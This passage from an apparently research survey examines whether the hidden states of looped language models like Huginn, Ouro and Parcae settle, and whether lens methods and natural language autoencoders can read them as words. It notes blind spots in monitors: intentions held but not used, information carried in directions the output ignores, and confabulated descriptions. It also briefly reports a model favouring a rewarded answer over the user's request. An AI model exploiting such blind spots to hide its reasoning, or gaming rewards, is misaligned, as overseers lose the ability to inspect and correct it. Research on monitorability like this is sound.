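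In a controlled experiment, they also replaced $A$ in a small Parcae model with a single number, $\rho$. They trained versions with different values of $\rho$ on up to 16 loops and ran them for up to 128. With $\rho = 0.25$, the states and prediction quality stayed steady. With $\rho = 1$, the states kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. This is good evidence that stability lets a model run for more loops than it did in training, but it doesn't show that the extra loops do anything useful.

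### Eight models compared

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight models using a looser criterion. They called a token settled if the state's average step size in the last third of the loops was less than a quarter of its average in the first third. They called a token decided at the first loop after which the model's top-ranked next token no longer changed. They also checked how often the top-ranked token matched the prompt's actual next token.

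| Model | Prompt enters | Tokens that settle | Answer tokens decided at loop 1 | Prompt tokens predicted correctly, first → last loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | every loop | 98–99% | 33% | 45% → 62% |
| Parcae | every loop | 100% | 88% | 37% → 40% |
| Rec-OLMo | every loop | 100% | 88% | 44% → 45% |
| LoopUS | once | 100% | 33% | 24% → 42% |
| Ouro-2.6B | once | 93–96% | 89% | 56% → 60% |
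| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | once | 86–92% | 85% | 48% → 45% |
| Ouro-1.4B | once | 10–19% | 80% | 53% → 58% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | once | 40–62% | 76% | 48% → 46% |

(Rec-OLMo and LoopUS are conversions of ordinary language models, and LoopUS has a gate that smooths its updates. The Thinking models are Ouro models with further training in written reasoning.)

The three models that receive the prompt at every loop settle for 98–100% of tokens, consistent with what Blayney and colleagues found. Ouro-2.6B meets the criterion without receiving the prompt at every loop. Olszowiec and colleagues attribute the gap between the two Ouro models to size, but the larger model also has 48 layers in its block, compared with 24 in the smaller, so six loops take a token through 288 layers instead of 144. The larger model may settle for more tokens just because it has done more computation.

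A token can meet the criterion without its state reaching a fixed point. Suppose a state moves in a straight line with steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The token counts as settled because the last step is a fifth of the first, but if the steps keep shrinking this way, the state will eventually move arbitrarily far. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, which gave them five steps, as in this example. Blayney and colleagues found somewhat similar behavior in Ouro-1.4B over 128 loops, where the steps became small but the state never reached a fixed point. Six loops are too few to tell whether Ouro-2.6B would do the same.

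These results barely changed on harder problems. Between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition maths, the share of tokens that settled changed by less than 3 percentage points, and the number of times per token that the top-ranked token changed during the loop differed by less than 0.08. Huginn was an exception on arithmetic, where the number of changes per token rose from 1.3 with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers.

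Looped models may still work harder on harder problems. These averages cover all the tokens of an answer, and most words in a worked solution are easy to predict whatever the problem's level. A model can also respond to a harder problem by writing more steps. The short arithmetic questions leave less room for either effect, which may be why a difference showed up there.

### A fixed prediction

In six of the eight models, the first loop determined 76–89% of answer tokens. Huginn reached 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. LoopUS determined a third of its tokens in the first loop and nearly all of them by the second.

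A model's prediction can therefore stop changing long before its state settles. This happens for most tokens in Ouro-1.4B, although few of its states settle within six loops. In the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73–88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the top-ranked token had stopped changing. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) explain how the answer can stay the same in Huginn and Ouro-1.4B while the candidates' scores keep changing. If every candidate's score rises by 4, the ranking and the probabilities stay the same. A candidate that trails the leader by 6 can also gain 3 on it without overtaking it. When Luo and Yu took into account which candidates gained and how far behind they were, they could confirm much earlier in the loop that the answer wouldn't change. But the calculation requires the completed run,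 so a model couldn't use it to decide when to stop.

Designers who want a model to stop by itself have to choose what must stabilise before it stops. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model stops when its hidden state stabilises, while *Looped Actor* (2026) adapts that model to stop when its output probabilities stabilise. Ouro's stopping gate ran the model for 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top-ranked token had stabilised.

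The 76–89% figure measures how often the first loop's prediction matches the model's final output, right or wrong, across every token of the answer. It therefore doesn't show that the first loop solves most problems. If a model settles on "therefore" in the first loop but needs four loops for the number that follows, the average will hide the one token where the calculation happens.

### Recovery from noise

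If a fixed point is an attractor, a disturbed state should return to it. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the loop's starting state and compared each model's answers with and without it. Noise 50 times as large as the state had little effect on how often Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo wrote broken text or refused a request. Noise four times as large as the state made LoopUS and every Ouro model write broken or unrelated text. With noise twice as large as the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote mostly fluent text but refused 25% of safety-related requests, down from 73% without noise. Few of its answers to requests it no longer refused were harmful, because it had often misread the request.

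This contrast is weaker evidence about the pull of fixed points than it seems. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo start from random numbers anyway, and they receive an undamaged prompt at the next loop. In Ouro and LoopUS, the starting state is the loop's only copy of the prompt, so the noise destroys information that no fixed point could restore, however strong its pull.

The robust models also did not return to exactly the same state. At the highest noise level, the similarity between their noisy and noise-free answers was 0.39 to 0.77, where 1 means identical text. The models always wrote their top-ranked token, so identical final states would have produced identical answers. In Huginn, the average distance between noisy and noise-free states at the last loop was still 93–97% of what it had been after the first. That figure probably understates how much looping brings the states together, because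 once two answers differ by a word, the later states should differ too. A cleaner test would add the noise halfway through the loops and compare states only up to the first word that differs.

### When more loops make predictions worse

The two base Ouro models, which were trained with four loops, predicted prompt tokens best at loop 3 or 4. Two further loops lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 60.5% to 58.0%. The Thinking models usually predicted best at loop 1 or 2. Over six loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking changed 7.0% of its predictions from wrong to right and 9.1% from right to wrong.

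Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is the clearest case of a model that settles while its predictions get worse. It met the criterion for settling on 86–92% of tokens, but its log-loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the true tokens, was 22% higher at the last loop than at the first. However, the model was predicting the words in a question, and further training in writing solutions may have made it worse at that without making it worse at maths.

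Extra loops can also hurt performance on whole problems, not just predictions made while reading. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ouro-1.4B solved 76.9% of grade-school maths problems with two loops, 75.2% with four and 58.2% with eight. Researchers call this decline overthinking. Olszowiec and colleagues found that for 3–11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop made the right prediction but the last loop didn't. A majority vote across the loops never beat the best single loop, and nobody has found a simple way to pick out the right predictions.

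### Settled on the wrong answer

It is easier to check whether a settled state is correct in models that solve puzzles, because every loop produces a complete solution. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a looped network with 27 million parameters that reads a whole Sudoku and fills in every cell at once. Its training method traces errors back through only the final update of each loop. The justification for this shortcut assumes that the correct solution is a fixed point.

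In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that this assumption can fail. On very hard puzzles like those it was trained on, HRM kept a correct solution once it had one. On Sudokus with only one row or one cell missing, it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. In some of the other cases, it found the solution within a few loops and then overwrote it, and in a few it never filled in a single missing cell correctly. These failures disappeared when Ren and Liu added partly solved puzzles to the training data.

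On hard puzzles, some runs instead converged to a fixed point whose grid was wrong. Others stayed near such a point for many loops, then moved abruptly to the correct solution. Ren and Liu examined one of these cases by starting the model from different states. If it started nearer the correct fixed point, it solved the puzzle in one or two loops, and if it started nearer the false one, it stayed there for a long time or permanently. The false solution had fewer repeated digits than the grids immediately around it, so a model that worked by reducing repeated digits would get stuck there. Ren and Liu don't claim that HRM works this way.

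The runs that escape matter as much as the ones that don't, because they look finished before their most important step. While such a run lingers, its state and answer barely change, so a monitor that waited for the state to stop moving would read the wrong solution.

Settling is still a useful sign of a correct answer. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared 93 Sudokus that HRM solved with 107 that it failed. In the solved ones, the state's steps shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09 and the states gathered in a compact cluster. In the failed ones, the states remained spread out and kept oscillating. Failure to settle is therefore a good warning of a wrong answer, but a model that settles can still be wrong because it may have reached a false fixed point.

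The two studies disagree about how HRM reaches its answers. Ren and Liu call it guessing, because the error on a single puzzle stays flat for many loops and then drops suddenly to zero. Rodrigues and Kang call it gradual refinement, partly because accuracy rises steadily over the 16 loops and freezing part of the state early lowers accuracy. Their evidence on this point is mostly averages, which would also improve gradually if each puzzle were solved suddenly but at a different loop. Ren and Liu found a smooth curve too when they averaged over puzzles. The averages therefore fit both explanations, but the individual runs favour Ren and Liu, at least for hard Sudokus.

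Models behave differently on mazes. In Rodrigues and Kang's tests, a single update raised the share of valid paths from 24.7% to 88.7%, and later updates raised it to about 93%. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that states change early on mazes and over more steps on Sudoku, with no single sharp change on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. A rule for when to read a model's state would have to differ between tasks, even for the same architecture.

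Ren and Liu also improved HRM by giving it more chances to land near the right fixed point. They had it solve nine more versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, then took a majority vote among the runs that stopped on their own. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the partly solved puzzles and a vote across several saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9%. Voting helped here, unlike in the language models, probably because separate runs can end up at different fixed points, while the loops of one run all follow the same path.

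### Training models to settle

Yang and colleagues treat a stable fixed point in a looped language model as the completion of its reasoning, and they train models to reach one. Their method, STARS, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, \lVert J v \rVert^2$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of one loop, and $v$ roughly estimates the direction that $J$ stretches most. The penalty therefore discourages the model from amplifying small disturbances. The method also randomly varies the number of loops during training. The table gives the average accuracy of Ouro-1.4B on five sets of maths problems.

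| Training | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

STARS gave the best result at every depth and removed much, but not all, of the decline after four loops. Ablations suggest that both the penalty and the random number of loops contributed. On four-digit addition, a small model trained with STARS stayed at 100% accuracy however many loops it ran.

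Yang and colleagues' experiments also show that stable states don't prove a model has finished reasoning. In some of their addition models, they placed the normalisation so that the states stayed bounded and converged, but accuracy fell as the loops continued, and the models settled into states that gave wrong sums. The penalty in STARS works because the ordinary loss also trains the model to give correct answers. Without that loss, the penalty would be just as low for a model that settled on wrong answers.

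*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) goes further and defines a model's output as the fixed point. In its Attractor Models, an ordinary stack of layers makes a first guess, and a smaller repeated block refines it until a further update would hardly change it. The block needs the first guess as input at every update. When the guess served only as the starting state, 12.4% of tokens converged within the allowed number of updates, compared with 99.7% when the researchers added it each time. An Attractor Model with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of the hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for the original HRM. A version with 7 million parameters solved 54.3%, fewer than a simpler, same-sized relative of HRM, so defining the answer as a fixed point isn't always an advantage.

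In the language versions, training moved the first guess so close to the fixed point that researchers could skip the repeated block when running the model and lose little accuracy. Without that block, the smallest model did at least as well as a Parcae model of the same size with eight loops. The number of loops a model needs before it settles is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning it has done, because training can move the same work into the layers before the loop. When that happens, researchers have very little reasoning to follow from one loop to the next.

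## Can the states between loops be read as words?

We can know that a looped model's state has stopped changing without knowing what the state contains. The most direct way to find out is to turn the state into words using parts of the model itself. Researchers have done this in three ways, each producing a ranked list of tokens. All three can produce nonsense even when the state contains the word the researchers are looking for.

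### Three lenses

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state. Before multiplying a state by the output matrix $W$, most language models rescale it to a standard size, so the full step is

$$U(h) = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$$

This assumes that intermediate states represent each word with the same direction as the final state does. That isn't guaranteed, because later layers may still have to convert the state into that form.

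Huginn has two closing layers, its coda, which do some of this converting. The coda lens runs a state through these layers, $C$, before the output step:

$$z = U\big(C(\mathrm{norm}(h))\big)$$

Using the coda to read hidden states as words assumes that it can handle states from anywhere in a loop, although in training it only receives states from the end of one.

The Jacobian lens comes from an Anthropic study of an ordinary transformer, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates what the layers between a state $h_v$ and a later target state $h_t$ would do to it, using an average Jacobian:

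$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad z = U(J_v\, h_v)$$

The average covers many prompts and positions, including later positions in the text, so the lens shows what a state tends to make the model write now or soon. It assumes that a small change to the state has roughly the same effect on every prompt. If strengthening some feature makes "Rome" more likely on half the prompts and less likely by the same amount on the other half, the average is zero and the lens doesn't show the effect.

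With this lens, Gurnee and colleagues found a band of middle layers whose states decode into words that the model is working with but hasn't written. Editing the states along the lens's directions changed the model's answers. They compared the band to the global workspace from cognitive science, a theory that the brain broadcasts a small set of contents that a person can report and use flexibly. They left open whether a looping model would also have such a band.

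### Looking for a chain of steps in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the logit and coda lenses to Huginn as it solved arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. They prompted the model with instructions and four worked examples to give only the answer, so any intermediate step had to happen in its hidden states. They ran the repeated block for 16 loops and decoded the state after each of its four layers.

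The two lenses gave opposite results. With the logit lens, many of the top tokens after the first three layers were numbers, but almost none were after the fourth. With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens after the fourth layer were numbers, but almost none were after the first two. In one example from the last loop, the logit lens decoded the fourth layer's state as "inc", "unity" and "friendships", and the coda lens decoded it as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to serve both the next loop and the coda. Someone who used only one lens would have drawn the wrong conclusion about some of the layers.

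Lu and colleagues then checked whether the steps appeared in order. In 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn works through the sum step by step, 6 should rise in the rankings first and 7 later. They tested this on 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and in which both numbers were single digits. For each lens, they used the layer it decoded best. Both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer ranked above the intermediate result from the start. At about loop 6, the order reversed on most questions. The model may have been using the intermediate result to revise its answer, but they didn't test this.

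They found little evidence of a latent chain, but allowed that one might exist in a form their tools couldn't detect. Their comparison used the word "the" as its baseline, so it can't show whether 6 and 7 rose because of the calculation or because the model was predicting some digit. A digit unrelated to the question would have been a better baseline.

There may also have been little for the lenses to find. Huginn answered only 19% of the full set of sums correctly. On grade-school word problems without written working, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32 and didn't improve further with 256. With written working, it solved at least 24.9%. The study is therefore better evidence about Huginn than about looped models in general.

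### How Italy disappears between two loops

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to Ouro-2.6B, to Huginn with 16 loops, and to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. They counted each application of a layer separately, so Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times, counts as having 192 layers.

One of their prompts was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". To complete it, a model has to work out that the country is Italy. Their first lens for Ouro targeted the final layer, as one would for an ordinary transformer, and it showed only punctuation in the first three loops. They then fitted a separate lens for each loop, targeting the end of that loop. In the middle layers of loop 1, these lenses showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In loops 2, 3 and 4, they showed "Italy".

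The states midway through loops 2 and 3 therefore both contain the concept of Italy. But when Wang and Reid used an average Jacobian to carry the loop-2 state forward to loop 3, Italy was only about a tenth as strong as in the real loop-3 state and no longer stood out from an unrelated concept. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen the same concept was preserved over a comparable distance, even though the overall match to the target state was worse.

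| Journey | Layers crossed | Overall match (cosine) | Does Italy survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to end | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

Wang and Reid attribute the loss to Ouro's training, which requires a prediction after every loop. The state at the end of each loop therefore has to be in a form that the output layer can decode, and the next loop has to convert it back into a form it can use. An average linear map can miss this conversion completely. Suppose the strength of Italy in the next loop is $x \cdot c$, where $x$ is its current strength and $c$ is another feature that equals 1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the rest. On every prompt, $x$ reaches the next loop at full strength, though its sign may flip. But the derivative with respect to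 $x$ is $c$, which averages to zero across prompts, so the lens maps $x$ to zero.

They also say that the boundary destroys the concept and the next loop derives it again. "Destroys" is stronger than this measurement supports, since the lens would give the same result if Italy crossed the boundary in a form that depends on the prompt. Ouro receives the prompt only once, so whatever loop 3 needs to derive Italy must be in the states it gets from loop 2.

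Their interventions are better evidence that later loops rebuild content. On questions whose answer depends on an unstated concept, they replaced that concept with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Replacing it in loops 2, 3 and 4 worked in 38% of trials, close to the 42% they achieved in Qwen, but replacing it only in loop 2 worked in 21%. In failed trials, the new answer typically rose to rank 7 by the end of loop 2, then fell to rank 44 by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place.

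Removing the direction for a question's key concept from loop 2 changed none of the 42 answers that Ouro had previously got right. But removing the ten directions that best described each state in loop 2 left only 6 of them correct. Removing the directions for ten random words, even across loops 2 to 4, left 37 correct. The later loops can evidently make up for a small deletion, but they depend on something that loop 2 computes.

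### A two-loop window in Huginn

Huginn doesn't have to make a prediction after each loop, and it has no boundary of this kind. But a Jacobian lens works only on states within about two loops of its target. Wang and Reid had Huginn name the capital of the country known for sushi. The lens aimed at the end of loop 4 ranked "Tokyo" first in loops 2 and 3, the lens aimed at loop 8 in loop 7, the lens aimed at loop 12 in loops 10 and 11, and the last lens in loops 14 and 15. So Tokyo is present from loop 2 onwards, but someone using only one lens would see it appear briefly near that lens's target.

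The spacing of the lenses can also create a false trend. With only four targets, the number of readable concepts in Huginn seemed to grow from loop to loop because the distance to the nearest target varied. When Wang and Reid added a target at the end of every loop, the number stayed roughly level after the first few loops and rose only in the coda.

Huginn's lenses for different loops are almost identical, so researchers could fit one loop's lens and reuse it for the others. Two lenses fitted separately for loops 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 when compared at the same distance from their targets.

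Tokyo stays readable in Huginn's states for 14 loops, but the model doesn't seem to be storing it. When Wang and Reid stopped feeding the prompt back in from loop 8 onwards, the expected answer fell from a median rank of 11 to 2,749 within one loop and then to about chance. Removing the prompt may have created a condition that never occurred in training, so their second experiment is more convincing. From a chosen loop onwards, they supplied a prompt that differed by one word. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the change came at loop 12, and the old answer faded within about two loops. So when a lens finds a concept in every loop, the model may be recomputing it from the prompt each time.

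### Redirecting a thought and reporting one

Wang and Reid also tested whether models could put the contents of their states into words. In one test, they replaced a concept the model had computed and was about to state, then checked whether the new concept appeared among the five most likely tokens. In another, they inserted a concept unrelated to the task and asked the model what it was thinking of.

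| Test | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a concept the model is about to state: new concept in the top five | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Insert an unrelated concept: model ranks it first when asked | 0% | 31% | 0% |

Huginn did best on the first test but failed the second completely. None of the 97 inserted concepts reached the top 100 tokens, however strongly the researchers inserted them. The strongest insertions did improve the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258, so a concept can evidently alter Huginn's state without the model being able to name it. Asking the model would therefore be a poor way to find out what its state contains.

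The 98% does not measure how well Huginn reports its reasoning. The intervention works only in the last loops before the output, where Huginn's states are already in a form close to the words it will produce. Changing a state there may be much like changing the answer itself.

Ouro was the only model to report inserted concepts, and the only one whose training required a prediction after every loop. Wang and Reid therefore link the reporting to this training, and Qwen's failure suggests that a larger model can't make up for its absence. But Ouro also differs from Huginn in its design, its training data and the way it receives the prompt, and with only one model of each kind, we can't tell which difference matters. Ouro could still report inserted concepts after further training, as Ouro-2.6B-Thinking reported 31% of them.

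### What an empty readout means

A readout can miss relevant content that is present in the states. Ouro's first three loops decoded to punctuation and Huginn's fourth layer to unrelated words, but in each case a different lens found relevant content. When a readout shows no relevant content, researchers should therefore first check whether it can detect something they know is there, such as a concept that changes the answer when they edit it.

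Even after this check, a Jacobian lens will miss some contents. The lens is built from the effect that a state has on later states, so it can't show anything that the model is holding but not currently using. Wang and Reid asked models to keep a list of words in mind and could decode an average of 0.7 words for Qwen, 2.4 for Ouro and 1.8 for Huginn. Another way of decoding with the same kind of lens roughly doubled all three averages, so they reflect the method more than the models' memory. This is a serious gap for a monitor, because a model waiting for the right moment to act on an intention would be holding the kind of content that the lens misses.

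Even a readout full of sensible words covers only part of a state. When Wang and Reid rebuilt states from the directions of up to 50 words each, the words accounted for 21.5% of the variance in Ouro, 10.2% in Huginn and 4.3% in Qwen. The rest isn't necessarily important, but researchers can't conclude that it's unimportant from a lens that doesn't show it.

### How training decides what is readable

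*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a looped model's training objective determines which intermediate states receive supervision. Ouro's training applies the output layer at the end of every loop, which makes the states there much easier to read as words than those in the middle of a loop. The logit lens's top token matched the model's actual next token at 64–71% of positions at the ends of loops, but at only 1–7% in the middle of loops.

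Huginn's states are weakly readable throughout. The logit lens gave the right token at 15–25% of positions in almost every loop, and at 63% after the coda. Wang and Reid think the states are readable throughout because Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, so over many examples its output layer had to work with states from every depth. They also found that readability within each loop peaked at the fourth layer, where Lu and colleagues had found almost no numbers with the same lens. Wang and Reid tested chat replies and Lu and colleagues tested sums, which may explain the conflict, but neither study checked this.

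Training a model to make a prediction after every loop still doesn't make everything in its states readable. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, call the gap the readout blind spot. Their example is the length of the state vector. Because the output step rescales each state, doubling a state's length leaves every prediction the same:

$$U(\alpha h) = U(h) \ \text{ for all } \alpha > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_h L \cdot h = 0$$

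The second equation says that the loss $L$ at that loop doesn't change when the state gets longer or shorter, so training gets no direct signal about length. Yet in the models they studied, the next loop starts from the full state and adds to it:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + B(\mathrm{norm}(h_k))$$

Length therefore carries over from loop to loop. It also affects how much each loop can change the prediction, which depends only on the state's direction. If a state has length 10, an update of length 1 at right angles to it turns it by almost 6 degrees. If the state has length 10,000, the same update turns it by about 0.006 degrees.

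To see what happens in practice, Sharma and Vu trained small looped models with four loops and a loss after each one. The table shows results for their models with 129 million parameters. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

| Output step in training | Length after four loops | Perplexity with one loop → four loops |
|---|---|---|
| Rescales the state | 56,051 | 4.98 → 4.97 |
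| Uses the state as it is | 77 | 4.68 → 4.55 |
| Rescales the state, with a penalty on length | 22 | 4.67 → 4.53 |

In the first model, the states grew so long that three more loops hardly changed the predictions. Shrinking each state back to the length it had after the first loop raised the loss by only 0.0005, so the extra length stored nothing important for the predictions.

The logit lens also misses differences in the length of a state, because it uses the same output step. Ouro avoids this problem by rescaling its states between loops. The output step can also remove other information, but Sharma and Vu tested only length. A model could in principle pass an intermediate result from loop to loop in a direction that the output layer ignores, and a loss on its predictions wouldn't discourage this.

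Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, describes a small looped model with 30 million parameters that learned 2,000 invented facts linking 200 entities. Its questions require it to follow a chain of these facts. Answers to one-step questions typically reached the top rank after one loop and answers to ten-step questions after four, so longer chains took more computation. But the logit lens never recovered the intermediate entities at any loop. After the answer appeared, the state kept moving, and about 96% of this movement (measured by squared distance) was along the direction of the state itself, which doesn't affect the output. Someone who measured only how far the state moved would have thought the model was still working on the problem.

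The model had trained on short chains before long ones, and the path-following models had trained on questions of every length, including short ones. Training a model to answer shorter questions may therefore encourage readable intermediate steps, but it doesn't ensure them. Lam-Muir likewise concludes that readability depends on how a model was trained. The evidence comes from two training runs with the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would change with a different seed.

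### Describing a state in sentences

A lens can return only single tokens, which is a problem if a state represents something like "the user is probably not a native English speaker". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a method that describes states in ordinary prose. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the state.

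Nobody knows the correct description of a hidden state, so the method scores descriptions by how well the reconstructor does. If $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average state, the score is

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average every time. Training from scratch produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. Training both copies on these guesses gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate reconstruction then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

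Some descriptions led to findings that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

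The researchers also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of a single state, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the model was using information about the reward, but it does little to support the other claims in the same description. In another experiment, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

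### Does a good reconstruction make the description true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had just read. Claims about the text's general theme were more reliable than names, quotations and other details. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so they expected further training to reduce the number of false claims, but it stayed about the same. When *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

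In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this is a flaw in the test itself. Reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify a state, but the description may still be inaccurate. Suppose the verbaliser names one particular king whenever a passage concerns his dynasty, even if the passage doesn't mention him. The reconstructor can learn that the king's name stands for the dynasty, and the false detail will then improve the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes cases in which a reconstruction depends on the wording of false statements.

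In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions identified the states they belonged to perfectly. But the result for telling a true description from a copy with one claim falsified had a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.73, which includes chance. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the real state. An error that matters to a reader can therefore be far too small to detect from the reconstruction score.

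The method is still useful because its descriptions can suggest hypotheses that researchers would never have thought to test with a probe, as happened with the Russian replies. But the evidence for these hypotheses has to come from another source, such as the training data or an intervention.

### Trying this on latent reasoners

No one appears to have published a natural language autoencoder for a looped or continuous-thought model. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) lists verbalising and probing hidden states as ways to monitor models that no longer write out their reasoning.

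The first difficulty would be the guesses used to start training, which Claude writes from the text up to a given token. A looped model produces several states for the same token, so all of them would get the same guess. The verbaliser would begin by describing the text and would have to learn the differences between loops from the reconstruction reward alone. That might work, because mentioning how far a calculation has got could make the states easier to reconstruct. But any other wording that reliably distinguished loop 2 from loop 3 would get just as high a reward.

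A more serious difficulty is that the verbaliser is itself a language model and can reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer things that the state doesn't contain. If a state held only the question 3 × 4 + 5, the verbaliser might work out the 12 and report it as the model's intermediate result. With arithmetic, researchers could at least test for this by giving the verbaliser a state from before the model had started on the multiplication. If the description still mentioned 12, they would know that the verbaliser had calculated it.

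## What do the continuous thoughts of Coconut and CODI compute?

A continuous thought goes back into the model where a token would normally go, so researchers have used the logit lens to check which tokens the thoughts of Coconut and CODI resemble. They have proposed two accounts of what the thoughts do. In one, Coconut's thoughts hold several lines of reasoning, which the model searches in parallel. In the other, CODI's thoughts work like a scratchpad where the model stores intermediate results it needs later. The scratchpad account is much better supported, though almost all the evidence for it comes from arithmetic.

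### A search and a scratchpad

The search account comes from logic puzzles. Hao and colleagues wrote a set of them, ProsQA, to test Coconut. Each puzzle lists statements such as "Tom is a bompus" and "Every bompus is a wumpus", then asks which category Tom belongs to. The invented words form a network of links with many dead ends, and an answer takes three to six steps. A model that writes out its reasoning has to pick one link at a time. When Hao and colleagues decoded Coconut's thoughts, they found probability on several candidates for the next link, and they suggested that the model was following several paths at once. (Connor Dilgren and Sarah Wiegreffe describe this work, and the two studies that follow, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*)

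Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked out how such a search could run in *Reasoning by Superposition*. Let $u_v$ be the embedding of category $v$, and let $V_i$ be the set of categories that the model can reach from the start in $i$ steps. Thought $i$ is then the average

$$z_i = \frac{1}{|V_i|} \sum_{v \in V_i} u_v$$

If the text links Tom to "bompus" and "lempus", the first thought is the average of their two embeddings. If all embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, the product $u_v^\top z_1$ is 0.5 for those two categories and 0 for the rest. Each later thought averages the categories one link further on. This is breadth-first search, which explores all paths to the same depth before going deeper. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch and found that its thoughts had larger products with reachable categories than with unreachable ones.

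The scratchpad account began with Shen and colleagues' own analysis of CODI. On maths problems that the model answered correctly, they found intermediate results among a thought's five highest-scoring tokens, and the numbers used to compute each result among the ten tokens that the thought attended to most. The forum user neverix, who reproduced this analysis in *neverix's Shortform*, learned from one of the researchers that they had averaged attention over every layer and head.

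### Does Coconut need to search?

If a model searches in its thoughts and relies on the result, removing the thoughts should change its answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of two language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion), each with six thoughts. They then ended latent mode early, after zero to five thoughts, and measured how much of the reasoning a model needed before its answer stopped changing. For comparison, they cut whole steps from the written reasoning of models that reason in text.

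| Model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| Llama, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |

(PrOntoQA is an older set of logic puzzles, and the arithmetic problems are grade-school word problems.)

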